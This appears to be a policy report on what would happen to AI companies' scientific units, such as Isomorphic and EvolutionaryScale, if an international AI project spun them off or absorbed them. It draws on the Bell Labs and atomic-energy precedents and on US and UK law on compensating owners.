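EvolutionaryScale, which Meta's former protein researchers founded, announced $142 million in funding in June 2024 and agreed to join Biohub 17 months later. Isomorphic has raised 54 times as much without testing a drug in a person. Both had respected scientists and strong models, so something else must explain their different outcomes.

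EvolutionaryScale and Isomorphic had different plans for earning money. EvolutionaryScale meant to sell drug companies access to its model and give academics free versions, while competing with free models from other groups. Isomorphic designs molecules and gets a share of the proceeds if they become medicines. That share could be worth far more than a software licence, so investors may accept a long wait for it.

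Isomorphic also benefited from its deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis, mainly because they showed that two large drug companies took its technology seriously. The two companies together paid $82.5 million upfront, which is more than half of EvolutionaryScale's entire funding round but only about 1% of what Isomorphic has since raised from investors.

Alphabet's support probably made the biggest difference. Alphabet paid for Isomorphic's first four years, including £182 million through an American holding company. Ben Zercher, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told BioSpace that investors had been pressing other AI drug developers for clinical results, while Isomorphic's Alphabet backing and "DeepMind halo" let it escape that pressure. The May round was then the second largest in biotechnology, behind the $3 billion that Altos Labs raised in 2022, and the November round was larger than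 both. EvolutionaryScale had no parent company, and its $142 million would have lasted less than two years at Isomorphic's 2023 rate of spending.

EvolutionaryScale may not have been in trouble, however. Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* (2025) reports that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative bought it for an undisclosed price, so its investors may have made or lost money. Its scientists might also reasonably have preferred Biohub's resources to another year of fundraising. Zuckerberg and Chan describe a large cluster of chips for biological research and the largest datasets on types of human cell.

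EvolutionaryScale lasted only briefly as a company, but its team has kept working. Biohub (2026) released three free tools in May, six months after the deal was announced. One is an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted protein structures, compared with more than 600 million in the database the team built at Meta. Researchers used another, ESMFold2, to design proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, between 36% and 88% of the small designed proteins bound, as did 15% to 29% of the designs derived from antibodies.

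Two cases can't show how a typical unit would do. Isomorphic has always had Alphabet's generous backing, so its funding doesn't show how it would do without a parent company. Both companies do protein research that drug companies will pay for, but a mathematics team has no such customers. Both also became separate companies when investors were eager to fund AI. If a treaty forced several labs to sell their science units at once, buyers would know that the sellers had no choice and could wait for lower prices.

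The funding of Dean's company, Discovery Loop, suggests that famous researchers can raise money even without a subsidiary's history. The company closed a $1.2 billion round within about four months of its founding, or $28 million for each of its 43 employees. Alphabet invested here too, but Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round. The comparison has a serious weakness, however, because Discovery Loop automates AI R&D, the activity that an international project would most want to stop elsewhere. Dean reports more than 5,000 automated "improvement loops", in which AI agents work on the company's own models and infrastructure. Investors might pay much less for a science unit that had to promise never to automate AI R&D.

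### Four possible new owners

**Private investors** could pay the most for Isomorphic, and Alphabet would receive the proceeds from any shares it sold. Other scientists would probably gain little. Google DeepMind described the AlphaFold models in detail in journals, but Isomorphic's 27-page report on its design engine contains little information about how to reproduce it. "The problem, of course, is that we know nothing of the details," the Columbia University biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi told Scientific American. The secrecy may only delay others. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop the open model Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential to Isomorphic's results and expects open models to catch up. Investors who need a return would still have good reason to keep the next advance secret.

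**A drug company** could use the engine immediately and train it on decades of its own unpublished measurements. It would also compete with Isomorphic's other partners. If Lilly bought Isomorphic, Novartis would have to trust Lilly with its undisclosed drug targets or try to leave its contract. BioNTech, the German vaccine maker, set a partial precedent when it bought the AI company InstaDeep in 2023 and said it would keep serving outside clients. Rival drug companies would want stronger guarantees than InstaDeep's customers, many of which worked in other industries. Open science would probably do worst under this owner, since drug companies rarely publish data that could help a competitor.

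**A non-profit** is the best of these owners for outside researchers, judging by Biohub's free releases. Drug companies also gain, because they can use good open models without paying to develop them. But a non-profit can't offer its scientists shares that might make them rich, and it depends on its donors' continued interest. Axios notes that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative was long known for funding education and housing before it concentrated on biology. Rives's team benefited from that change, but it could suffer if the donors' interests changed again in ten years. Few donors could fund clinical trials for 20 drugs, so Isomorphic would be poorly suited to non-profit ownership unless it sold its drug programmes first.

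**A public institute** would suit work that governments already pay for. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental organisation, has run its own AI forecasting system since February 2025 and would be an obvious home for Google DeepMind's weather models. The public would gain most, through better forecasts and open data. Salaries would be the main difficulty, because few public bodies could match the £280,000 that Isomorphic spent on each employee in 2023. Public AI research also still relies on help from companies. In July 2026, Google announced a $40 million commitment to the Genesis Mission, the American government's programme for AI in science (Kohli and Narain, *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery*). A public institute could lose such help if Google's AI business shrank.

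A unit's legal form would not settle whether it stayed independent or kept its models open. EvolutionaryScale was a public-benefit company, as Discovery Loop is now, and it still gave up its independence. Governments that wanted the models to stay open would have to make that a condition of the sale.

### What happened to Bell Labs

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, is the best precedent for a science unit that loses its parent's monopoly income. Its scientists invented the transistor in 1947 and later the Unix operating system. AT&T's local telephone companies paid a small percentage of their revenue towards Bell Labs' research, and regulators let them recover the cost through customers' bills. Bell Labs could therefore plan decades ahead, much as Google DeepMind's scientists can while advertising pays for their work.

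In 1982 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional groups on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept Bell Labs. The regional groups set up their own research company, Bellcore, and staffed it partly with people from Bell Labs.

Three years after the break-up, there was little visible damage to basic science at Bell Labs. In 1985 Steven Chu and colleagues there used lasers to cool atoms almost to absolute zero, and in 1986 Arthur Ashkin's group showed that a laser beam could hold tiny particles in place. Both achievements later won Nobel Prizes.

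The decline took longer. In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent, which took most of Bell Labs with it. Lucent had no telephone customers to pay for research and had to compete for every sale. Its revenue fell from about $38 billion in 1999 to under $9 billion in 2003. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and two years later the combined company withdrew from basic physics research. The regional groups that had founded Bellcore were becoming competitors and no longer wanted to share a laboratory, so they sold it in 1997 to SAIC, a defence and technology contractor.

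The wider industry became more inventive, at least as measured by patents. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that American patenting in telecommunications rose by about 19% after the break-up, with the increase coming from companies outside the old Bell System. Bell itself patented less, but its number of top inventions held steady. Patents are a poor measure of basic science, though, and *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (National Research Council, 2006) found that the industry had cut back on long-term research and moved towards work with quicker returns. These findings can both be true if new competitors produced many useful products but nobody replaced the laboratory that could wait 20 years for results.

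In a 1956 antitrust settlement, the US government made AT&T license all its existing patents, most of them free of charge. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found a lasting increase in innovation, but only in fields outside telecommunications, because AT&T could not shut out competitors there. By analogy, free licences to Google DeepMind's scientific patents, including those behind AlphaFold, would help other biologists most if they could also get chips and general-purpose models. An international project that controlled both could cancel much of the benefit.

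The history of Bell Labs suggests that Google DeepMind's science teams would be at greater risk in the second decade after leaving the company than in the first year. A weather or genomics team could leave with its models, a few years' money and an enthusiastic new owner, and do excellent work until the money ran out. To guard against this, a sale agreement could include an endowment that funds the team from investment income. At a 4% annual payout, a team that cost $75 million a year would need an endowment of about $1.9 billion.

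## What would happen to science inside the project?

If the project absorbed the science divisions, governments would pay the scientists' salaries and computing bills, which would solve the funding problem that a spin-off faces. The scientists would also move into a secure organisation whose main task was to build and control general-purpose AI. None of the drafts covers drug trials or scientific publication in any detail, so the evidence here comes from their general rules, drug law, and the American government's monopoly over atomic energy after 1946.

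### Reasons to absorb the units

Scientists inside the project could use a better general-purpose model than anyone outside it. An exempt unit would have to buy access and accept filters on biological questions, while an absorbed team might get the unfiltered model. This would matter most for AlphaEvolve and the AI co-scientist, which can't work without a general-purpose model.

Access to new models might still be slow. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes that a project run by the US government alone should have a board of technical experts that could approve or refuse research uses of a newly trained model. A protein team inside the project might have to wait for that approval while outside customers were already using an older model.

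Science would also give the project results to show the public. Member governments could more easily defend very expensive training runs if the results included new medicines. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the American bomb programme in 1947, used radioisotopes in this way. These are radioactive forms of elements, which doctors use to trace and treat disease. A press release that the Commission drafted in 1951 called them "the single most important contribution of atomic energy to peacetime welfare" (Creager, 2009, *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953*).

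Absorption would also keep scarce staff together. If the project took both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic, people who had worked across the two companies would not have to choose between them, and nobody would need to divide the rights to AlphaFold 3.

A company also couldn't hide forbidden AI work in a biology team that it no longer owned. But Biohub and the Arc Institute, which don't belong to AI labs, would still be training large biology models outside the project, so inspectors would have to watch some biology laboratories anyway.

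### Competition for chips and people

Training specialised models would use very little of the project's compute. Training AlphaFold 3 took one 25,000th of 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold for Forethought's limit. If the project set aside 1% of the compute for one 10²⁷ FLOP run, its scientists could train nine models as large as ESM3.

Heavy use of the general-purpose model would cost much more. Science agents would need the same chips as the project's safety researchers, who could reasonably argue that their experiments were more urgent. Forethought's draft does not list budgets among the major decisions, so the United States could cut the science budget with its 52% of the votes alone.

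The project's scientists would be harder to protect than its chips. Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team while the company was competing with other labs on AI agents, and a project racing to make superintelligence safe would have a better reason to move its best machine-learning researchers away from science. To prevent this, the founders could give science its own director and budget, and let scientists refuse a transfer.

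### Secrecy and publication

Under strict security at many American government facilities, Belfield writes, staff work in small windowless rooms without their phones. Their vetting can cover their finances and sexual preferences, and they may need permission to attend a conference abroad. Some facilities accept only citizens. Belfield expects such rules to severely damage recruitment, retention and the speed of research at AI companies. Isomorphic, which has staff in Britain, Switzerland and the United States, might lose people who could not get clearance or did not want it.

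The project could still publish many biological results safely, because a protein's structure does not reveal the weights of the model that predicted it. Keeping methods secret would be a bigger problem, since outside scientists cannot repeat a result without knowing the model behind it. Isomorphic's scientists already work under commercial secrecy, so they would notice less difference than Google DeepMind's genomics and weather teams, which are used to publishing.

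US Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) kept information about atomic weapons, nuclear power and the production of bomb material secret until the Atomic Energy Commission released it. But when the Commission paid for outside research, it could not add conditions that stopped scientists from publishing research outside those subjects. An AI project could similarly keep its training methods secret unless somebody cleared them for release, and publish its biology research unless somebody objected.

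The project could also keep the scientists outside the secure area. Hastings-Woodhouse would do this for a team that develops ways to verify treaties, because its work is less sensitive than the AI models and does not depend on them. Weather forecasting meets both conditions, but AlphaEvolve needs the project's model. Belfield suggests that the project could transfer its weights securely to licensed companies or public agencies, which would adapt the model for particular uses under monitoring. A science unit that needs the model could be one of these licensees, though every additional site with a copy of the weights would give thieves another target.

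### Who would run a drug trial?

Every clinical trial has a sponsor, the organisation that takes legal responsibility for it. The sponsor oversees the trial, reports serious side effects, and makes sure that insurance or some other arrangement covers injured patients. It can hire a contractor to do most of the work but remains responsible.

Intergovernmental bodies can sponsor clinical trials. A research programme based at the World Health Organization sponsored trials of moxidectin, a treatment for river blindness, before a non-profit company took the drug over and won American approval in 2018. But intergovernmental bodies usually have some immunity from national courts, so a patient injured by the project's drug might be unable to sue. The project would need to waive its immunity or run its trials through an ordinary insured company.

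For Isomorphic, the answers would depend on whether a drug already had a partner:

| Decision | Cancer programme with Merck | Isomorphic's own programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who sponsors the trials? | Merck | The project, its subsidiary or a new partner |
| Who is liable to patients? | Mainly Merck | The sponsor and its insurer |
| Who sets the price? | Merck | The project or a company that buys the rights |
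| What must the project supply? | Designs and confidentiality | Money, trial staff and a manufacturer |

### A partnered programme

Suppose the project absorbed Isomorphic while its scientists were still designing molecules for Merck. If the project bought Isomorphic's shares, the company would still exist and its contract with Merck would normally continue, though the terms are not public and might let Merck leave after a change of owner. If the project took only the staff and software, it would usually need Merck's agreement to take over the contract.

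Design work could continue inside the secure facility. The scientists would send out chemical structures, and Merck would test them and send back the results. The two companies' chemists could no longer easily work side by side, and Merck would have to trust nine governments with data it had shared with one company.

Forethought's draft gives the project the rights to its own work, so Merck might need a two-thirds vote of governments to get the rights to each molecule designed after the transfer. The founders could avoid that by approving all existing contracts in a single vote at the start.

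Royalties would then go to the project. If the drug sold $1 billion a year and the royalty rate was 10%, the project would receive $100 million. If it paid all of that out according to Forethought's equity shares, the United States would get at least $52 million, and $10 million would go to the share reserved for countries in good standing.

### A wholly owned programme

Suppose that Isomorphic also had its own drug for an immune disease, ready for a first human trial. With no partner to take over, the project would have to pay for the trials itself or find a company that would. Trials for 20 drugs would cost about $6 billion, as much as three or four training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and the governors would have to explain those losses to their taxpayers.

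Pricing the project's drugs would be awkward because member governments would be both owners and customers. Britain, for example, would own part of the project, a British regulator would assess its drugs, and the National Health Service would buy them. A high price would bring in revenue but be hard to reconcile with the project's stated aim of benefiting all humanity. A low price would help patients but could undercut private companies developing similar drugs.

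Those companies would also object to depending on a competitor for the best AI model. They would probably demand that the project's drug business get no better access to it than they did. If the project agreed, it would give up one of the main reasons for absorbing Isomorphic.

### How results could leave the project

The project could avoid many of these conflicts by developing a drug only through its early trials and then passing it to a company. Forethought's draft allows this by a two-thirds vote but sets no terms. The governments would have to choose the company, agree on a price, and decide whether the rights would be exclusive. A drug company would probably insist on exclusivity because it would be paying for the later trials. The project could more easily license a protein model to many users at once.

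The cancer drug Taxol shows how much the terms matter. The US National Cancer Institute paid for much of the early research, and in 1991 it gave the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb exclusive use of its trial data. Regulators approved the drug the following year. By 2002 its worldwide sales had reached $9 billion, and the government had received $35 million in royalties, about 0.4% of sales. The project could ask for higher royalties, limit the price, or require a company to return the rights if it stopped development.

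There might also be no patent to transfer. American and British courts have ruled that only a human can be an inventor, so a molecule that the project's model designed with little human help might not qualify for a patent. A buyer would still get some protection, because drug regulators stop competitors for several years from relying on a new drug's trial data.

### Could absorption be reversed?

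Forethought's interim treaty has no clause on withdrawal or on dividing the assets if the project closed. Under the general law of treaties, members normally cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless they meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends limiting AI for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. Governments can relax the plan's caps on training compute by changing a number, but returning a science unit to its lab would be much harder.

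After five years inside the project, Isomorphic's patents would have used up a quarter of their 20-year term. Some of its scientists would have moved to the main model, and others might know secrets that restricted where they could work next. Its software might depend on a model that the project refused to release. Under Forethought's proposal, the project would encrypt its weights, divide them among the founders, and require two-thirds of the founders to unlock them. If the project stored a protein model this way, four of the nine founders could prevent its return.

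Intelsat, Forethought's model for the project, left government control in 2001, when it became a private company 37 years after it was founded. But Intelsat had a working satellite business to sell, while a science unit whose staff had dispersed might have only old software and patents.

The founders could make it easier to return Isomorphic to its former owners by keeping it as a separate subsidiary, with its own accounts and employment contracts. An independent custodian could hold a copy of its weights and code from the day of the transfer, and the former owners could have the first right to buy the company back. Competition authorities use similar "hold separate" orders when they may need to undo a merger. But a separate subsidiary would share fewer people and less computing power with the rest of the project.

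### The atomic monopoly of 1946

In August 1946, the Atomic Energy Act gave the US government, through the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) and of every plant that produced it, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Private companies could operate the plants under contract, much as an AI lab would work for Forethought's project.

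Congress treated patents differently according to their use:

- **Bomb material and weapons.** The Act revoked patents that were useful only for these purposes and banned new ones. If an invention also had other uses, the owner kept the rights to those.
- **Nuclear research.** Scientists could use any patented invention in their research without the owner's permission.
- **Other civilian uses.** The Commission could make owners license important patents to other companies at a reasonable royalty.

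Owners who lost existing rights could claim compensation from a board of the Commission's own employees, but they received little. The best-known claim came from Enrico Fermi's group, which had discovered in Rome how to make radioisotopes with slowed neutrons. Physics Today's *Patent Claim Settled* (1953) reported that the Commission paid $300,000 for the use and partial revocation of the group's 1940 patent. The patent's holders had demanded $10 million, according to *A contentious business* (Turchetti, 2009). By 1950, reactors were using the group's process to make 94 of the Commission's 109 radioactive products.

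Turchetti counts 38 claims between 1950 and 1976 and describes only two as successful. The board rejected a claim from Philips, the Dutch electronics company, which had held the European licence to Fermi's patent. Companies that held contracts with the owners of an absorbed science unit could also go uncompensated if the treaty covered only the owners.

Congress let doctors use atomic devices without a licence from the Commission. But Newman and Miller pointed out in *Patents and Atomic Energy* that only the Commission's licensees could benefit from compulsory patent licensing. The inventor of a cancer treatment device could therefore charge whatever hospitals would pay, while the inventor of an atomic battery might have to accept a reasonable royalty. The Commission's remedy was to buy or seize the patent. A treaty that exempted medical AI from its licensing rules could have the same unintended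 result.

The supply of radioisotopes was more successful. The Act allowed the Commission to sell them or give them away, with preference for research and medical treatment. The Commission had made nearly 64,000 shipments by 1955, according to Creager's *Life Atomic* (2013). The programme supplied some material free, and the Nuclear Museum credits it with helping bring nuclear medicine into widespread clinical use by the early 1950s. The Commission supported medical research but left most treatment to ordinary hospitals. The programme's success is therefore better evidence for supplying outside scientists with the project's tools than for bringing them into the project.

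Foreign users had a harder time. In September 1946 British researchers were still waiting for a small amount of radioactive phosphorus they had requested more than five months earlier. Once exports began the following year, foreign recipients had to report on their results twice a year and open their laboratories to visiting scientists. The Commission did not let them buy isotopes for industrial use until 1951. By then many had turned to Britain and Canada, which had fewer restrictions, and Creager reports that British exports overtook American ones within a year of starting. Customers of an AI monopoly could not switch to another supplier in this way.

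Commercial invention may have suffered more than science. Turchetti found no American patents on isotope production from before 1974, although research papers on isotopes multiplied. He argues that the monopoly had removed the financial reason to invent. He searched for words in patent titles and summaries, so he probably missed some patents.

### Reopening to industry in 1954

Congress ended the monopoly in stages. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run reactors under licence, gave them wider access to secret information, and restored ordinary patents for many civilian uses. The government kept ownership of the nuclear fuel for another ten years.

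Permission was not enough to create an industry, because companies feared that one accident could bankrupt them. In 1957 Congress capped their liability and promised up to $500 million of public money on top of private insurance. The first large nuclear plant built entirely with private money opened in Illinois in 1960. The Commission gradually handed isotope production to commercial suppliers. A drug company taking over the project's programmes might ask for similar protection against liability, particularly if it could not inspect the model that had designed the drugs.

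The comparison with AI is weakest on ownership. The American government had paid for most of the atomic industry it took over in 1946, whereas private investors and Alphabet paid for most of Isomorphic. American inventors could also challenge the Commission in court, but they might be unable to sue a treaty organisation with immunity.

Sharing an AI model would be riskier than sharing isotopes, because a customer can use the model's answers to train a competing model, whereas a hospital could not use isotopes to build a reactor. The project would therefore have to supervise its scientific users more closely than the Commission supervised hospitals.

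AI also changes much faster than reactors did. Congress waited eight years to reopen atomic energy to industry. The first AlphaFold won an international protein-prediction contest in December 2018. If a government had taken it over then and returned it eight years later, its owners would have got back a program that AlphaFold 2 had made obsolete in 2020.

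## Who could order the transfer, and what would owners be paid?

A treaty creating an international project would bind the governments that signed it, but it would not by itself transfer a company's shares, software or staff. In Britain, a treaty cannot change anyone's property rights until Parliament passes an Act. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that courts cannot enforce many treaties until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A treaty that took over companies would almost certainly need such a law.

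The United States and Britain matter most, because Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, while Isomorphic and Google DeepMind have their headquarters in London. Congress could order Alphabet to hand over its shares in Isomorphic, but the outside investors would keep theirs. British ministers might also block the deal, so in practice both governments would have to cooperate.

### What a president could do without Congress

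The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president direct private industry for national defence. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the Act's most established power lets the government require a company to fill government orders before those of other customers. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

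None of these powers transfers ownership, and they work best for things a company already sells. Isomorphic sells drug designs but not its design engine, so an order for the engine would be an order for a new product. Under the Act's regulations, companies can normally refuse such orders unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Some federal agencies believe they can compel companies to make new products. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks they could do so only if Congress had clearly said so. American officials would also struggle to enforce any order against a British company's London office.

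Computing power would be an easier target. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president might use the Act to reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train frontier models, though people dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts. The labs would keep their shareholders, but their science teams would have to share the remaining chips. Before controlling the general distribution of a material, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence. The president must also find that the government could not otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

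Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding law runs to 11 December (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*) and extends the Act until then (ASA, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*). In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years but allow priority orders only in declared emergencies and disasters.

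The original Act also let the government requisition property and facilities, but that power ended in 1953, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. A president who seized a lab without a new law would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could not, because neither the Constitution nor any Act of Congress authorised it. Truman's lawyers had described the requisition procedure in the Defense Production Act as too slow for the crisis. That procedure no longer exists, so a president today would need a new law like the one that created the atomic monopoly in 1946.

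A president could still try to buy a stake from a willing seller. In July 2025 the Pentagon used the Defense Production Act to agree to buy $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. Alphabet could refuse a similar offer for Isomorphic.

### When the American government has to pay

Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the government must pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. This normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on. Courts measure what the owner has lost, so Isomorphic's owners would not be owed more even if its models were especially useful to the project.

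Taking over a working business costs more than taking its equipment. During the Second World War the US Army ran a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the lower courts awarded its owners rent for the plant. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court ruled that the government also owed them for any lasting loss of customers. By the same reasoning, a government that took over Isomorphic would have to pay for much more than its computers.

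Restricting how owners use their property usually costs the government much less than taking it. The main precedent is *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). Penn Central, a railway company, wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys on top of Grand Central Terminal, and the city refused because the station was a protected landmark. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the city owed nothing. In such cases, courts weigh the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. They consider the property as a whole, and Penn Central could still run its station at a profit.

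Alphabet would probably lose a similar case over a limit on training compute, because it would keep its advertising business and most of its other assets. OpenAI would have a better argument, since the limit would affect its main business. But the government does not always have to pay owners even when it closes their business. In 1942 it shut non-essential gold mines so that their workers would move to more useful ones, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that it owed the mine owners nothing. OpenAI could reply that the mines closed only for part of a war, whereas an AI ban might be permanent.

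Copying a model falls between taking a company and restricting it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may have to pay if it discloses those it promised to keep confidential. A company whose weights the project copied would therefore have a plausible claim to compensation, even though it still had the originals.

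Patents are the easiest asset for the American government to use. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the government and contractors it authorises can use any American patent without the owner's permission. The owner cannot stop the use, but can sue the government for reasonable compensation. British law has a similar rule, called Crown use. An international project could rely on the American rule only if it showed that it was working for the United States. The rule also does not cover weights, private code or confidential data, so it would help the project very little with IsoDDE, whose most valuable parts are secret.

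### The order that withdrew two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could quickly restrict a model without buying anything. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence.

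At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

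The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs an export licence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that new rules usually require. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce official later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

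The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. Users also received only the model's answers, not its weights or code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Officials could argue that foreign companies might use the answers to train a copy. A legal technology company sued on 23 June.

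The government lifted the controls a week later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and significant computing power for testing, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the order helped turn a voluntary testing scheme into a de facto licensing system.

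A similar order covering Gemini could badly disrupt a science unit without changing who owns it. Google DeepMind's London staff would lose access to the model behind AlphaEvolve unless they were American citizens or permanent residents. The June episode lasted 19 days, which was too short to test whether the government would owe compensation if such an order became permanent.

Congress can also force a sale, but this takes longer. In April 2024 it ordered China's ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by January 2025 or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law, President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement, and the deal closed in January 2026. Vice-President JD Vance had valued the business at about $14 billion, far below many outside estimates. An appeals court rejected the argument that the law took TikTok's property, partly because the owner could still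 sell. If Congress ordered Alphabet to sell Isomorphic, Alphabet would likewise have to accept what buyers offered, and the government would pay nothing.

### What Parliament could do

The UK Parliament can nationalise a company within days by passing an Act. The government announced on 17 February 2008 that it would nationalise Northern Rock, a failing mortgage bank. Parliament passed the law by 21 February, and the government took ownership of the shares the next day.

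After about two years, the valuer decided that the bank's shareholders should be paid nothing. The law required the valuer to assume that the bank had no government support, without which it would have collapsed. Shareholders challenged this in the British courts and at the European Court of Human Rights, and lost. Isomorphic is not a failing bank, but the case shows how much a valuer's instructions can affect the price. If Parliament told a valuer to assume that Isomorphic had no access to Gemini or Google's chips, the price could fall sharply.

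Parliament can also take control of a company without taking ownership. On a single Saturday in April 2025, it passed a law that let ministers direct British Steel's Scunthorpe plant while the Chinese owner, Jingye, kept its shares. A similar law could require Google DeepMind to store its model weights securely or to stop a training run.

Google DeepMind would be harder to nationalise than Isomorphic. Parliament could take the shares of the British company that employs the London staff, but Alphabet would keep any patents, weights and data centres that its foreign companies owned.

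The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers intervene in other people's deals, but not begin a takeover themselves. They can review a purchase of shares or assets that might harm national security, then block it, attach conditions or order the buyer to sell. In 2022 they made Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in the Netherlands, sell at least 86% of a Welsh factory it had already bought. The same year they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing camera technology to a Chinese company. If an international project bought Isomorphic by agreement, ministers could require the project to keep the research in Britain. They could also review a transfer of weights or code alone.

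Owners would rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the property rights of people and companies. The leading case on nationalisation is *Lithgow and Others v. United Kingdom* (1986). In 1977 Parliament nationalised aircraft and shipbuilding companies. It based compensation on what their shares would have sold for in the six months to February 1974, although inflation had been high since then and some of the companies had grown. The former owners argued that they had received only a fraction of what their businesses were worth.

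The European Court of Human Rights ruled for Britain. It held that compensation must be reasonably related to the property's value, but that a government carrying out major economic reform may pay less than the full market price. Parliament could therefore choose a valuation date before Isomorphic's November 2026 funding round, so that the valuer could not simply adopt the price investors paid in that round. If British courts found the terms unfair, they could declare the Act incompatible with the Convention but could not strike it down.

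Foreign owners have a stronger position. The Convention also requires governments to respect the general principles of international law when they take property, and the *Lithgow* judges held that these principles protect only foreigners. Alphabet could argue that the principles entitle it to full market value even if a British shareholder would receive less.

Restrictions on how owners use their property rarely require compensation under the European Convention on Human Rights. When Britain banned most handguns in 1997, it paid people for the guns they surrendered but did not pay dealers for their lost future trade. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a dealer's complaint in 2000. A drug company that could no longer train large models would be in much the same position as the dealer.

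### Claims by investors from Abu Dhabi and Singapore

Some of Isomorphic's foreign shareholders could bring a claim outside the British courts. Many countries have signed investment treaties, which let an investor from one country take the other country's government to international arbitration. British treaties generally require prompt compensation at the investment's value just before the government took it or its plan to do so became public. This rule would stop Britain from announcing a takeover and then paying less because the announcement had lowered the value.

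| Investors | Home country | Investment treaty with Britain | Investment treaty with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | United Arab Emirates | Signed in 1992 | None |
| Temasek | Singapore | Signed in 1975 | Investment chapter of a 2004 trade agreement |
| Alphabet, Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and others | United States | None | Does not apply; American law protects them |

The largest owner, Alphabet, therefore has no investment treaty to rely on against Britain, but two funds with smaller stakes can rely on one. Suppose Temasek owned 1% of a company worth $50 billion, and Parliament paid half the market value. Temasek would receive $250 million and could ask a tribunal for the other $250 million.

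Neither fund would be certain to win. Both have links to governments, so Britain might object that these treaties protect investors, not states. But past tribunals have generally accepted claims from state-owned companies that were investing commercially. The funds also have not disclosed which of their companies hold the Isomorphic shares. If the holder is registered in a third country, a different treaty might apply, or no treaty might.

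A company would have a weaker claim against a compute limit than against nationalisation. In 2016 a tribunal rejected the tobacco company Philip Morris's claim over Uruguay's strict cigarette packaging rules, holding that they were a legitimate public health measure. A government could defend a limit on dangerous AI on similar grounds, provided it treated domestic and foreign companies alike.

### Drug partners and employees

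Isomorphic's four drug partners hold contracts, not shares, so a payment to shareholders would not compensate them. They would also have little protection under American law. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the year, so a customer, Omnia, could not buy the steel it had contracted for at less than the market price. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government had taken the steel, not the contract, and owed Omnia nothing. If an American law took Isomorphic's engine and left the company unable to deliver designs, its partners could also receive nothing.

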